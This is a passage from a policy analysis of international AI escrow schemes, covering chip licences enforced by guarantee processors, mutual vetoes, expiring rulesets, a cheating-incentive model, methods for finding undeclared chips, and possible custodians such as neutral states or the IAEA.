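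Escrow could also cover what a state needs to make more chips. Iran could replace the uranium it shipped to Russia because it kept its centrifuges, and a state that can quickly replace forfeited chips could escape its commitment in a similar way. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, most of which comes from three companies in South Korea and the United States. A custodian could hold the supply and release enough memory for ten new chips whenever four finished ones arrived at the neutral site. The depositor then couldn't expand at home without adding to its deposit. But the custodian would have to control nearly all new memory, since a secret stockpile would defeat the scheme. Stored memory also earns nothing and soon goes out of date.

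The machines that make chips would take longer to replace. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the finest patterns, and most leading AI chips come from factories in Taiwan. The United States could not deposit most of this equipment because it doesn't own it. It could ask allied governments to promise to cut off its supply after a breach, but China would have to believe that they would keep that promise against a much stronger America.

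## Licences that let each side stop the other's chips

A state could also keep all its chips at home and share only the permission to run them. Each chip would need an operating licence, a signed permission that expires, and the rival would have a say in renewing it. If the state broke its promise, its chips would stop within days or weeks.

Licences would avoid some problems of the neutral data centre. They could cover all 10 million chips in the earlier example instead of the 4 million sent abroad, and if factories built the mechanism into every new chip, the deposit would grow with production. A rival that refused to renew the licences by mistake could also renew them the next day. But the owner still has the chips and can take them apart, so the reconstitution time is how long the owner would need to defeat the mechanism or make chips without it.

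### How an operating licence works

Intel already sells some processors with features that work only under a licence, as Harack and colleagues point out. A licence for an AI chip could work like this:

1. The manufacturer gives each chip its own secret key, which never leaves the chip. A registry records the matching public key and the chip's owner. Nvidia's H100 already has a secret key of this kind.
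2. When the chip needs a licence, the licensing system sends it a random string. The chip signs the string with its key and sends it back, which shows that this particular chip is asking now.
3. The licensing system signs a short message that names the chip and sets a limit, such as 30 days or a certain number of calculations.
4. The chip checks the signature and runs until it reaches the limit.
5. The chip then asks again. If no valid licence arrives, it stops or slows down drastically.

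The chip stops when its licence expires. It needs no shutdown order, so the owner can't keep it running by unplugging the network cable.

The exchange of random strings prevents the owner from collecting years of licences in advance. It also provides a warning, because a late request may mean that someone was tampering with the chip in a laboratory. Harack and colleagues suggest that a late request could trigger an inspection, but AI chips often fail, so a missing request is only weak evidence of tampering.

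A time limit requires a clock that the owner can't slow down. A limit on the number of calculations needs no clock, but it lets the owner leave chips idle and save the unused allowance for a breach. A licence could set both limits.

The licence could arrive over a network or, at a site with no outside connection, by courier. Couriers would be practical for monthly licences but not for hourly ones. Harack and colleagues also speculate that a licence could set how fast the chip runs. In a minor dispute, one state might then slow the other's chips to 90 per cent of full speed, and the other could do the same in return, without either stopping the other's chips entirely.

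### The guarantee processor and its enclosure

An owner that could bypass the chip's licence check would not need a licence. The rival therefore has to trust the part that does the checking, but it can't easily inspect a leading AI chip, which has tens of billions of transistors in dozens of layers. According to Harack and colleagues, nobody knows how to examine all of them without destroying the chip, or how to prove that two chips are identical.

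The flexHEG design puts the check in a separate, simpler chip called the guarantee processor. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* places this processor between the AI chip and the rest of the world, where it can read everything that passes in either direction. Both chips share a sealed enclosure that wipes the secret keys, including the one the chip uses to prove its claims, if it detects tampering. The enclosure could also permanently disable the AI chip by blowing a large number of microscopic fuses. The designers keep this self-destruct mechanism separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody, including a rival that could let the chips' licences lapse, can trigger it remotely.

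Guarantee processors can also exchange signed messages, so thousands of them could detect that they are working on one large computation. The two states could then require a licence only for large training runs. A state that broke its promise would lose the ability to train a new leading model, but its hospitals and businesses could keep using their existing models. The processors could measure a computation's size much more easily than its purpose, since a drug company and a weapons laboratory may run the same calculations.

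### How rivals could come to trust the design

The quickest option would be to adapt security chips already on sale, after an international review. Aarne and Petrie doubt that this would satisfy rival states for long. Manufacturers design commercial chips to resist weaker attackers, and reviewers can miss a deliberate flaw. Aarne and Petrie mention the suspicion that the US National Security Agency planted such a flaw in an American standard for generating random numbers.

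If the two states designed the mechanism together, each would have to justify every choice to the other, which would make a hidden flaw much harder to introduce. Joint design matters most for the enclosure, because engineers can check software and the logic of a simple chip mathematically but have no equally reliable way to check physical defences.

States that could not cooperate even this far might use the paired processors mentioned earlier, one from each bloc, and place one bloc's enclosure inside the other's. Aarne and Petrie suggest that this might raise the cost of security from 5 to 10 per cent. However, if the device stops whenever its two processors disagree, either bloc can stop it with a deliberate fault. Each bloc could also build the enclosures for the other's chips, since it would want them to be hard to open. Aarne and Petrie reject this for the guarantee processor, because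 its builder could hide a flaw that let it stop the other side's chips at will.

Inspectors would also have to watch the factories and take some finished devices apart. Examining one device in 1,000 would give them a 63 per cent chance of picking at least one sabotaged device if there were 1,000 of them. The chance would be over 99 per cent if there were 5,000, but only 1 per cent if there were ten. Sampling therefore protects licences better than secrets, since one compromised device may be enough to steal a model's weights.

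### Who would issue the licences

Harack and colleagues compare three places for the licensing system.

The chip owner could run the licensing system, with the rival monitoring every licence issued. The owner could then leave the agreement at any time and keep all its chips. The rival would get a warning but could not stop the owner. Similarly, the Maoists in Nepal held the key to their weapons containers, while the UN had an alarm.

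If the rival ran the licensing system, an owner that broke the agreement would lose the use of its chips for a time that depended on the design. Harack and colleagues think the owner might easily rebuild racks of chips that had only a simple external lock, but a lock inside the chip might be extremely hard to defeat. They compare each side licensing the other's chips to the mutual vulnerability of nuclear deterrence, and admit that the arrangement looks like a weakness to the owner at first glance.

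The third option is to distribute the system among several holders by secret sharing, so that no holder can issue a licence alone. If there were five holders and all had to take part, any of them could stop the owner's chips, and so could a bomb that destroyed any one holder's share. If any three were enough, the system would survive the loss of two. But an owner that held one share would then need only two allies among the other four to keep its chips running after a breach, so the choice of holders would matter as much as the cryptography.

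### The mutual veto

In the simplest form of Aarne and Petrie's mutual veto, each bloc licenses the other's chips. They don't expect either bloc to refuse licences regularly. The lagging state would mainly use the veto as leverage to persuade the leader to slow down or share its technology. They see the veto as a less explosive version of "mutual assured AI malfunction", a proposal by Dan Hendrycks and others in which states deter each other from seeking dominance through AI by threatening to sabotage each other's projects. A narrower veto, covering only new kinds of training run or much larger deployments, would be harder to build.

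Aarne and Petrie also describe nearly the opposite arrangement, in which a licence from any one of several major states is enough. An owner would then lose the use of its chips only if all of those states refused. This protects owners well against a hostile rival, but it cannot restrain a leader that is one of the issuing states or has a loyal ally among them.

### Rules that expire

Guarantee processors could also enforce common rules, such as a limit on the size of training runs. Appendix A of *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* sets out how states might change these rules. A small group of approvers, probably major states or blocs, would each have a signing key, and a chip would accept new rules only if every approver had signed them. Each version of the rules would in effect be a single licence for every chip, because it would expire, and a chip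 whose rules had expired would lock until its owner installed a newer version. A version might last one month at first, while engineers were still finding faults, and later about three months.

If the approvers could not agree on the next version, all the chips would stop. An approver could exploit this by demanding concessions in return for its signature. An approver that had secretly learned to bypass the mechanism on its own chips would be especially dangerous, because it could refuse to sign and disable everybody else's chips while its own kept running.

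Aarne and Petrie would therefore let some of the approvers extend the current version. If one signature were enough, however, a state could publicly agree to stricter rules and then secretly extend the old ones for some of its own data centres. They suggest several remedies:

- An extension could require a majority. With three approvers, though, two could join forces and threaten the third.
- Chips could report which version they were running and refuse to return to an older one. A state might still claim that the chips that failed to report had been lost in transit.
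- Each approver's signing key could be inside a guarantee processor that numbered everything it signed, so that the approver could not secretly sign two conflicting versions. Researchers have yet to work out the details.

An escrow with only two approvers would face a harder choice over who must sign an extension of the rules. If both had to sign, either could demand concessions by threatening to shut the other down. If one signature were enough, neither could shut the other down, but the leader could keep old rules in force after progress in AI had made them too weak. A third approver could settle such disputes, and it would then do much of a custodian's work.

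A fallback ruleset would make disagreement less dangerous. A chip whose rules had expired could still do any calculation as part of a small enough cluster, and perhaps run models that the approvers had already accepted as safe. A breakdown in talks would then interrupt the development of new models but leave many everyday services running. Aarne and Petrie compare the fallback to a bill of rights, but expect it to be too difficult for the earliest devices.

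They also consider a ratchet, under which the rules could only become more permissive. Owners would not have to fear abusive rules in future, but the states could not tighten the rules in response to a newly discovered danger or force owners to install security fixes.

### Whether cheating would pay

Appendix B of the same report models two states that have joined an agreement. Keeping it is worth 1 to each. If one cheats and the other finds out, both start an unrestricted race. Winning the race is worth W, and both losing it and a catastrophe that harms everyone are worth 0. Let r be the chance of a catastrophe during the race, and s the chance that the first state to cheat would win if there were none. Neither state gains by cheating if

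W(1 − r)s < 1.

Aarne and Petrie assume that W is at most 1.5 and that r is at least 10 per cent. They base r partly on a 2023 survey in which the median machine-learning researcher put the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction at 5 per cent or more, and they expect the risk to be higher without cooperation. With W at 1.5 and r at 10 per cent, a side gains from cheating only if its chance of winning is above 74 per cent. They think inspectors could detect cheating quickly enough to keep the cheater's chance below that.

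The result depends heavily on W, the value of winning. If W is 2, the threshold falls to 56 per cent, and it returns to about 75 per cent only if r, the risk of catastrophe, is one in three. If r is above 1 − 1/W, which is one-third when W is 1.5, a state does worse by cheating even if it is sure to win. (The report prints this limit as 1/W, which does not follow from its own inequality.)

These numbers are less encouraging for a state close to a decisive strategic advantage. If it has a 95 per cent chance of winning, it will keep to the agreement only if it thinks the risk of catastrophe is above about 30 per cent. That figure assumes it values victory at 1.5, and it may well value it more. The model also assumes that defeat is as bad as extinction, which Aarne and Petrie admit is unrealistic. If defeat were worth 0.3 instead of 0, the original threshold of 74 per cent would fall to 68.

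They also compare different agreements and warn about locks. If the hardware only reports what each state is doing, a state that detects cheating can drop its own restrictions at once. If the hardware enforces the rules, a state that secretly learns to unlock its chips can race ahead while its rival's chips are still locked. They therefore think agreements based on verification would probably be more stable, as long as the verification works. They make an exception for cases where a few hours of cheating could be decisive, but did not find that plausible in 2025.

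### How long a licence should last

A state whose renewals are refused can use its chips until their licences expire, so 30-day licences give it up to 30 days to act. Shorter licences would give it less time but make an accidental or malicious shutdown more damaging. The table shows both effects for chips that renew only when their licences expire, with expiry dates spread evenly.

| Licence length | Longest use after a refusal | Total work left, in days at full capacity | Chips stopped by a three-day outage of the licensing system |
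|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 1 day | 0.5 | 100% |
| 7 days | 7 days | 3.5 | 43% |
| 30 days | 30 days | 15 | 10% |
| 90 days | 90 days | 45 | 3% |

A state that planned its breach would try to renew as many licences as it could just beforehand, so its rival should expect 30-day licences to allow nearly 30 days of work, not 15. That is nearly a third of the 90-day training run in the earlier example. Any delay in detecting the breach adds to this. If the rival took 20 days to notice, the state would have up to 50 days, more than half the run.

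Allowing chips to renew early would protect honest owners from outages. If every chip renewed at least five days before its licence expired, a three-day outage would stop none of them. But an owner who cheated could also keep using its chips for at least five days after the other side refused to renew their licences.

A deliberate shutdown could be much worse than an outage. A state might refuse all renewals at the start of a war, or threaten to do so in a trade dispute. The other side could retaliate by refusing renewals too, but the leader would usually have more to lose, because it would have more chips and its economy would rely on them more. If licences lasted one day, the leader's government would have only hours to negotiate before hospitals and banks began to lose their AI systems.

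The two states could give different chips licences of different lengths, perhaps a week for those that train new models and a year for those that serve the public. Aarne and Petrie suggest a similar scheme, in which the veto covers only chips for research and development. The guarantee processors would then have to stop the owner from training models on the chips with long licences.

The system also has to withstand attacks by third parties. Anyone who stole the signing key could issue false licences, and the lock would fail without anyone noticing. An attacker who destroyed the key or blocked the messages could stop the chips. Spare copies of the key would reduce the risk of a shutdown but give thieves more places to steal it from.

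### What existed by late 2026

The design in the main flexHEG reports, published in April 2025, is still a proposal. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* predicted that American export controls and companies' wish to protect their models would drive the development of its components. Chips on sale in late 2026 have secret keys and confidential computing, but none has a guarantee processor and enclosure that rival states have agreed to trust.

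Software that tracks chips is more developed. At the end of November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (newer companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to run its Fleet Intelligence software (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). The software already covers more than 100,000 chips, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). It estimates their locations from server data and signal delays. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that answers within a millisecond is at most 150 kilometres away. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, that such methods are accurate to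 about 20 miles at best. This is usually enough to show which country a chip is in, but not whether it is still in an approved building.

Congress may soon make chip tracking compulsory. By 4 December 2026, leaders of both chambers had agreed to add the Chip Security Act to the annual defence bill, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). The act would require the Commerce Department to make rules for tracking advanced AI chips after export, by locating them or monitoring inventories. The Semiconductor Industry Association had called the act's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said Nvidia's staff had told him privately that the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

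Tracking lets the United States locate a chip but does not let anyone stop it. China has reacted strongly to the possibility that chips it buys could be tracked or shut down. In July 2025, its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. The regulator referred to American lawmakers' calls for tracking and to American experts' claims that Nvidia already had the technology to locate chips and shut them down remotely. Nvidia denied that its chips contained any backdoor or kill switch. It also argued that chips should never have them, because hackers could exploit them, and cited the failure of the Clipper chip as a warning. Chinese authorities then discouraged companies from buying the H20, though they may also have wanted to help Chinese chipmakers.

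The dispute was about controls that the United States alone might hold. A mutual veto would also give China power over American chips and a role in designing the mechanism, and this might make the mechanism more acceptable to Beijing but less acceptable to Washington. China's own AI chips would need the mechanism too, because otherwise the United States would have no licences to refuse.

### Chips that lack the mechanism

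Millions of AI chips already in use lack the mechanism to enforce such a licence. Aarne and Petrie propose a census of these chips based on manufacturers' records. They expect most of the chips to be fairly easy to find, because a few companies hold them in a limited number of large data centres. Owners could send some back to have the mechanism fitted, and inspectors would check that nobody was assembling the rest into large unregistered clusters. Aarne and Petrie would probably exempt gaming chips, since a state that bought enough of them to matter would attract attention. A government could still hide some chips from the census, and refusing licences would have no effect on those.

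If computing capacity kept growing at the 3.3-fold a year that Epoch AI has estimated, and every new chip had the mechanism, the old chips would provide about 30 per cent of capacity after one year and 9 per cent after two. For licences to cover nine-tenths of a leader's capacity in 2030, manufacturers would therefore have to start building the mechanism into all new chips by about 2028. But the old chips would be as powerful as before. A leader with 10 million of them could still finish the same 90-day training run after its rival had refused every licence, and better training methods would produce a better model from it. The refusal would take away only the capacity added since the agreement.

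## Finding weights and chips that were never deposited

An escrow covers only what a state has declared, so it depends on the depositor having no other weights or chips that could do the same job. If the depositor does have them, a lock fails. A bond becomes weaker, because hidden chips make losing the deposited ones easier to bear. In a conditional transfer, the rival might receive a model that the depositor has secretly surpassed.

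A state can't prove that it has no undeposited weights or chips just by showing what it has. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) adapts a framework from the IAEA, whose inspectors check that a country's declarations are both correct and complete. For AI, complete declarations would include every large use of a known data centre and every large cluster of chips. Baker and colleagues point out that a cheating state would choose the route inspectors were least likely to detect, so the weakest check largely determines the strength of the whole system. In the earlier example, the deposit had to be 625 if the chance of detection was 80 per cent. If inspectors would catch 80 per cent of breaches at declared sites but only 30 per cent at secret ones, the deposit would have to be about 1,670.

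### What each kind of cheating needs

A copy of the one-terabyte model in the earlier example would fit on a pocket-sized drive, and no search of a whole country could find it. Baker and colleagues base their checks on chips partly because data and algorithms take up so little space. An insider or a spy might reveal a hidden copy, but the main protection against one is the locked boundary around the training run.

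A state can run a large hidden model on a single rack of 72 chips, but it would need many racks to run thousands of copies working on weapons or software. The methods that Baker and colleagues describe are for activities that use thousands of chips for several months. Smaller activities could escape detection, and they admit that a leading model might be dangerous even if only a few copies were running.

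Training a successor to the locked model is the kind of cheating inspectors have the best chance of detecting, because it usually takes the most chips. Leading developers were already close to using hundreds of thousands of chips in early 2025, according to Baker and colleagues. But a state that had kept a copy of the locked model could improve it with further training, which may take far less computation than starting again.

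### Following chips from the factory

Scher and Thiergart would mainly track chips rather than search for secret data centres. Fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced chips. Inspectors would watch these factories, register each new chip, and check its location periodically until it was destroyed. Aarne and Petrie would also register data centres, chip factories and some of the machines inside them, and inspect all of these at random.

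The inspectors would not have to check every chip. If they test each one with probability r, and a cheat has altered n of them, all n escape with probability (1 − r)ⁿ. The chance of testing at least one altered chip is therefore

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ.

For 1,000 altered chips and a testing rate of 1 in 1,000, this formula gives the 63 per cent mentioned for sabotaged devices. (Aarne and Petrie's footnote mistakenly labels the formula as the chance of testing none of the altered chips.) The calculation assumes that a test always recognises an altered chip. If the tests miss half of the alterations, the chance of catching the cheat falls to 39 per cent.

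The same formula works for missing chips. Suppose a state has registered 10 million chips and moves 5,000 of them to a secret site. If inspectors ask to see one registered chip in 1,000, they have a better than 99 per cent chance of asking for at least one of the missing chips. The state might reply that those chips had broken. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to halt work towards superintelligence, anticipates this excuse in its draft treaty of November 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under the draft, a broken chip counts as working until inspectors have certified its destruction.

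Sampling can't reveal chips that were never on the register. Manufacturers sold millions of chips before anyone kept a register, and the MIRI draft estimates that smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. A government could also press its own companies to falsify their records. For these reasons, Aarne and Petrie think it would be very hard to prove that a government has no secret data centres. But they expect a census could reduce unaccounted capacity to roughly that of other marginal sources, such as gaming chips.

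Tracking may also become less reliable against a state with a large lead in AI. Scher and Thiergart warn that superintelligent systems might find new ways to make advanced chips outside the supply chain that inspectors watch. A rival would most want an escrow when the depositor was close to having such systems.

### Satellites, electricity and searches

A data centre with hundreds of thousands of chips uses about as much electricity as a small city. Satellites can see its substation and power lines and measure its waste heat. According to the MIRI draft, intelligence services could probably find sites as small as about 10,000 H100-equivalents. Inspectors might also visit aluminium smelters and desalination plants, which use comparable amounts of power, to check that nobody had converted them into data centres.

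These methods are much less reliable for smaller sites. Scher and Thiergart calculate that 5,000 H100s need about 6 megawatts, similar to 5,500 American homes. Around 500 data centres worldwide had a capacity of more than 10 megawatts in 2023, so a state could hide the chips among ordinary computers. It could also power them with a naval reactor. The United States has at least 100 of these, and most could supply several such clusters. The amount of work chips do per watt also grows about 1.6-fold each year, so after two years the same 6 megawatts could run the equivalent of 12,800 H100s.

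Satellites can observe a country without its permission. *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, a 2024 paper, sorts ten methods partly by access, separating those that need little or none from those that need the suspected country's approval. Searches need approval, and inspectors have to know where to search. Baker and colleagues therefore treat both satellite images and searches of suspect sites as supplements to other methods. A state could build a data centre underground or underwater, for example. But few companies know how to build one underwater, and their employees might reveal the project.

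### Employees and spies

A secret project also depends on its people keeping quiet. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, and these lists probably leave out the people who built and maintained the data centres. An agreement could reward whistleblowers and give employees regular meetings with inspectors, which would make it harder for an employer to silence them. Inspectors could also interview employees and look for inconsistencies in their accounts.

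The sampling formula gives a rough idea of how the number of employees affects the chance of exposure. If each of 287 people independently had a 1 per cent chance of revealing the project, the chance that at least one would is 94 per cent. With 30 people it would be 26 per cent. A government would choose loyal people and watch them closely, so the real chances could be much lower. Baker and colleagues expect whistleblowing and interviews to become less effective as AI takes over more of the engineering and a project needs fewer people.

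Intelligence agencies would search for undeposited weights and chips whether or not an agreement required it. Aarne and Petrie suggest that agencies might watch a rival's AI researchers for changes in behaviour that could indicate a secret project. Agencies have found hidden nuclear sites before. One of Aarne and Petrie's examples is Operation Outside the Box, Israel's 2007 attack on a suspected reactor in Syria. The example is worrying because an escrow is meant to prevent such attacks, and a state that finds a secret site may bomb it before telling inspectors.

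### The thresholds in MIRI's draft treaty

The MIRI draft is far more restrictive than an escrow, since it would stop all countries from advancing towards superintelligence. Its estimates of how quickly governments could find clusters of different sizes are still useful here.

The draft measures training by the number of arithmetic operations it takes. It would ban runs of more than 10²⁴ operations, about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. The limit for further training of an existing model would be 10²³. Within 120 days, each country would have to place every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents in a declared facility open to inspectors. It would then update its register at least every 90 days.

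The table shows how long clusters of different sizes would take to reach the banned level, and the draft's estimate of when authorities would be monitoring them.

| Cluster size in H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Target for monitoring all clusters of this size |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
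| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |

MIRI's researchers describe many of the draft's numbers as guesses. The timetable also assumes that governments have prepared in advance and want to find the chips in their own countries. Such governments could check sales records, offer compensation and require companies to report their clusters. None of this would work against a government that was hiding chips itself, and the draft acknowledges that a secret state project would be a significant challenge. Scher, who also worked on the draft, wrote with Thiergart a year earlier that a state could probably hide clusters of 5,000 chips. A rival should therefore not rely on the ten-day target for clusters of 1,000 chips.

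### Why a cheat needs fewer chips each year

Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by about two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 would have needed about 1,000 in 2024. Progress can also come in jumps. In the same research, the transformer, the design behind modern language models, accounts for a 7.2-fold saving by itself.

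The MIRI draft would ban much AI research to slow this progress. Two states with an escrow would probably want to continue their research, so their inspectors would have to look for clusters a third as large each year. MIRI's researchers think that without restrictions on research, any system of checks that was not draconian would last only a few years before consumer computers became powerful enough to matter.

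Better algorithms help honest developers too, and whoever has the most chips should still have the best models. A rival that mainly fears falling behind might therefore tolerate a small hidden cluster, as long as its own models keep improving. A rival that fears one particular ability, such as tracking its submarines, has less reason to tolerate one, because that ability takes less computing power every year.

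A cheating state could also spread its chips over many sites. Google trained an early Gemini model in several data centres at once, and Scher and Thiergart expect training across many smaller sites to become practical. In their example, 20 sites with 5,000 chips each do the work of one site with 100,000. A state could easily afford this even if it made the training run 30 per cent more expensive.

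Each of the 20 sites would be hard to see from space, but together they would need more builders, technicians and guards than a single site would. If each site had a 10 per cent chance of exposure, the chance that at least one was exposed would be 88 per cent. Inspectors checking the register would also be just as likely to notice 100,000 missing chips if they were in 20 buildings as if they were in one.

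### Inspections and military secrets

Some of the best hiding places are military sites. Many data centres run classified networks, and Scher and Thiergart expect governments to resist inspections of them. Submarine bases would be even more sensitive. If an escrow were meant to calm fears about nuclear forces, neither side would want inspectors to learn anything that might help to find its submarines.

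A rival could use a list of data centres to choose targets. The MIRI draft argues that this is an advantage, since states that could more easily watch and strike each other's chips in a crisis would be less tempted to break the treaty. A depositor that fears a preventive attack may well disagree. Baker and colleagues reply that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were despite a similar risk.

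Baker and colleagues also describe ways to protect secrets during inspections. Officials of the host country accompany nuclear inspectors throughout their visits, and they could do the same at data centres. A computer that both sides had secured could examine the records of what a chip had been doing and release only a yes or no. This would work well at a declared site, but it would not help inspectors search a bunker for hidden chips, because they would have to see the bunker.

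Scher and Thiergart propose ways to reduce the number of places inspectors need to search. In 2024, non-AI work accounted for more than 80 per cent of data centres' electricity use, so inspectors who tracked AI chips could leave most classified computers alone. They also advise governments not to put AI chips in sensitive military facilities. A government that put them there anyway would have a plausible reason to keep inspectors out.

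Inspectors could learn something about a closed base without entering it. The MIRI draft cites the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which let inspectors stationed outside a former missile factory weigh any vehicle large enough to carry a missile and, in some cases, X-ray it. Inspectors outside a military base could check the lorries going in and measure the electricity supply. Chips are much easier to smuggle than missiles, but a cluster of 5,000 would also need servers, cables and cooling equipment. Unless the base had its own reactor, limiting its electricity would restrict how many chips it could run, even if inspectors missed the delivery.

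Mobile weapons would be even harder to check. Harack and colleagues expect severe political obstacles to detailed rules for AI in such devices. They also suggest movable containers for military models, but inspectors could not routinely check the chips inside. The rival would have to assume that the containers were full and decide whether it could accept that.

### How much hidden capacity an escrow could tolerate

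A bond could still work even if a state hid a fairly large stock of chips. In the earlier example, a state that forfeited 4 million chips still had 6 million at home and needed 150 days for a training run. It would need about 148 days with 100,000 hidden chips and 129 with a million. The forfeited chips would still be a serious loss, and a million hidden ones would be difficult to power in secret.

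A lock is more sensitive to hidden chips, because they might be the depositor's only way to train a replacement. Suppose the locked model took 90 days to train on 500,000 chips, which is closer to the scale of leading models in early 2025 than the 10 million chips in the earlier example. The table shows how long a hidden stock would take to train an equivalent model, ignoring efficiency lost by spreading the work over several sites.

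| Hidden chips | Number of sites with 5,000 chips | Time with today's methods | Time if the computation needed falls to a third each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 1 | 25 years | 3.9 years |
| 25,000 | 5 | 4.9 years | 2.4 years |
| 100,000 | 20 | 1.2 years | 1.2 years |
| 250,000 | 50 | 6 months | 6 months |

In the last column, the cheat waits for the best time to start. With 5,000 chips, it would wait about three years, until the run needed only a twenty-seventh of the computation, and then finish in another 11 months. By then the new model would only match one almost four years old, which might no longer worry a rival that had kept improving its own models.

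A rival that needed six months to protect itself could tolerate almost 250,000 hidden chips if it was sure to notice the training run on its first day. But if the chips were well hidden, it might never notice the run, and the lock would have to hold for as long as the promise of restraint was meant to last. For a promise of three years, the rival could accept one secret site with 5,000 chips, but not five such sites. Satellites would probably miss all five, so the rival would have to rely on the chip register and on people who knew about the sites.

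These delays disappear if the depositor has also kept a copy of the locked weights, because it would not need to train anything. Five thousand chips would fill about 70 racks, and the depositor could start using them to work on weapons or cyberattacks the same day. The rival can therefore accept a few thousand hidden chips only if it is confident that no copy of the weights left the building where the developers trained the model.

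## Who holds the deposit and under what law

Even a complete deposit gives a rival little protection if the depositor can bribe or frighten the custodian into handing it back. The depositor takes a risk too, because the custodian might keep the deposit or give it to the rival when nobody has broken the agreement. The custodian could be a neutral state, an international organisation, a body the two rivals run together or an automatic device. Only a state has its own territory, so the other three would need a host state.

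### A neutral state

A neutral state is the simplest custodian for a bond, because it has the police and soldiers to take the chips after a breach. Harack and colleagues note that an outside power could guard a site in another country, as states guard their embassies, but that the host could still seize it by force. Although this is a danger for most purposes, a bond requires it, since a deposit that the host can't take would not deter anyone.

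A small country holding the deposit may not dare to seize a great power's property. The United States could threaten the holder with tariffs, withdraw military protection or offer it cheap access to advanced AI. China could pay it to declare a breach that never happened.

Harack and colleagues suggest using several neutral sites in different countries, so that no host can demand concessions by threatening to shut its site down. Suppose that a depositor breaks its promise and that each host has a 30 per cent chance of giving in to pressure and returning the chips. If one country holds all 4 million chips from the earlier example, the depositor has a 30 per cent chance of keeping everything. If four countries hold a million each and decide independently, the chance is below 1 per cent. The depositor loses 2.8 million chips on average in both cases, so the main effect of using several hosts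 is to make it much less likely that the depositor loses nothing. A great power could threaten all four hosts at once, in which case their decisions would not be independent.

A host might refuse to return the chips even if the depositor kept its word. Harack and colleagues see little reason to think that a neutral data centre would give its host much power, but they mainly discuss centres that check compliance. Four million chips would have been about a quarter of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. A country that could run them for itself would have a strong motive to keep them, which is another reason to use hardware that stops working if somebody seizes it.

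The depositor could respond to a dishonest host with lawsuits or sanctions. If it sent troops to recover its chips, the rival would struggle to tell whether the depositor was correcting an injustice or starting the attack that the escrow was meant to prevent.

### An international organisation

The IAEA already has the legal power to hold nuclear material for its members. Under Article IX of its Statute, members can offer material to the agency and either store it themselves or, if the agency agrees, keep it in the agency's depots. The agency must protect what it holds against theft, sabotage and "forcible seizure", and must avoid concentrating large amounts in any one country or region.

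Article XII.A.5 is closer to an escrow. Reactors produce plutonium as a by-product, and a state with a stockpile of separated plutonium could quickly make weapons from it. The article lets the agency require a state to deposit any such material beyond what it needs for research or its reactors. The agency must return the material "promptly" when the state asks, but the state may use it only for peaceful purposes and under continued inspection. The power applies only to projects the agency assists and to other arrangements where the parties ask it to apply safeguards.

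The IAEA has never run a plutonium store of this kind. Kupp (1983), in *Purpose and Objectives for International Plutonium Storage*, dates the article to 1956. In 1978 the agency's director general set up an expert group, with members from most countries with advanced nuclear programmes, to turn it into a working scheme. According to Turrentine (1983), in *International Plutonium Storage*, the group worked on a single approach until some participants "broke ranks", and it finished in late 1982 with three alternatives.

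Another expert group, reporting to the IAEA (2005), concluded that earlier attempts to put nuclear facilities under multilateral control had produced no tangible results. Governments had not considered the spread of nuclear weapons a serious enough danger, the economic incentives were usually weak, and countries worried about losing their fuel supply. National pride also played a part. Most of these reasons could apply to AI chips, though a government that expected a preventive war would take the danger more seriously.

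The Statute also shows who could influence such a custodian. The agency's staff, including its guards, may not take instructions from governments, but it has no army. Its 35-member Board of Governors decides most questions by simple majority, so no single country can block a decision. But the Board reports breaches to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China each have a veto. The United States also pays about a quarter of the agency's regular budget and could withhold the money. An escrow organisation would be safer if the rivals paid several years in advance.

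If the organisation refused to return a deposit, the depositor would need a way to challenge the refusal. Under Article XVII of the IAEA Statute, disputes about the Statute that negotiation does not settle go to the International Court of Justice unless the parties agree on another method. A new organisation would need a similar rule and a faster procedure, because chips could lose much of their value during a long case.

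Members can't require the IAEA to keep their material separate from everyone else's, a rule that would need to change for AI. It makes sense for uranium because kilograms of the same enrichment are interchangeable. It might also work for identical chips, but a depositor of model weights would want its own model back and would not want the keys mixed up.

Under some proposals for an "IAEA for AI", the agency would not hold deposits. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes an agency that would certify countries' rules for advanced AI. Countries without a certificate could not import the best chips, so they would lose future chips rather than the chips they already own, which a bond would put at risk. The import ban would be a weak restraint on the United States, because US companies design most of these chips and the US government already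 controls their export.

### A joint body of the two rivals

Two rivals may not need an international organisation. Harack and colleagues think such institutions are most useful when three or more states have to follow complicated procedures together. The rivals could instead run the site jointly, each with its own layer of security checks. As in the neutral data centre described earlier, each could veto anything entering or leaving, and could wipe or destroy the data storage devices.

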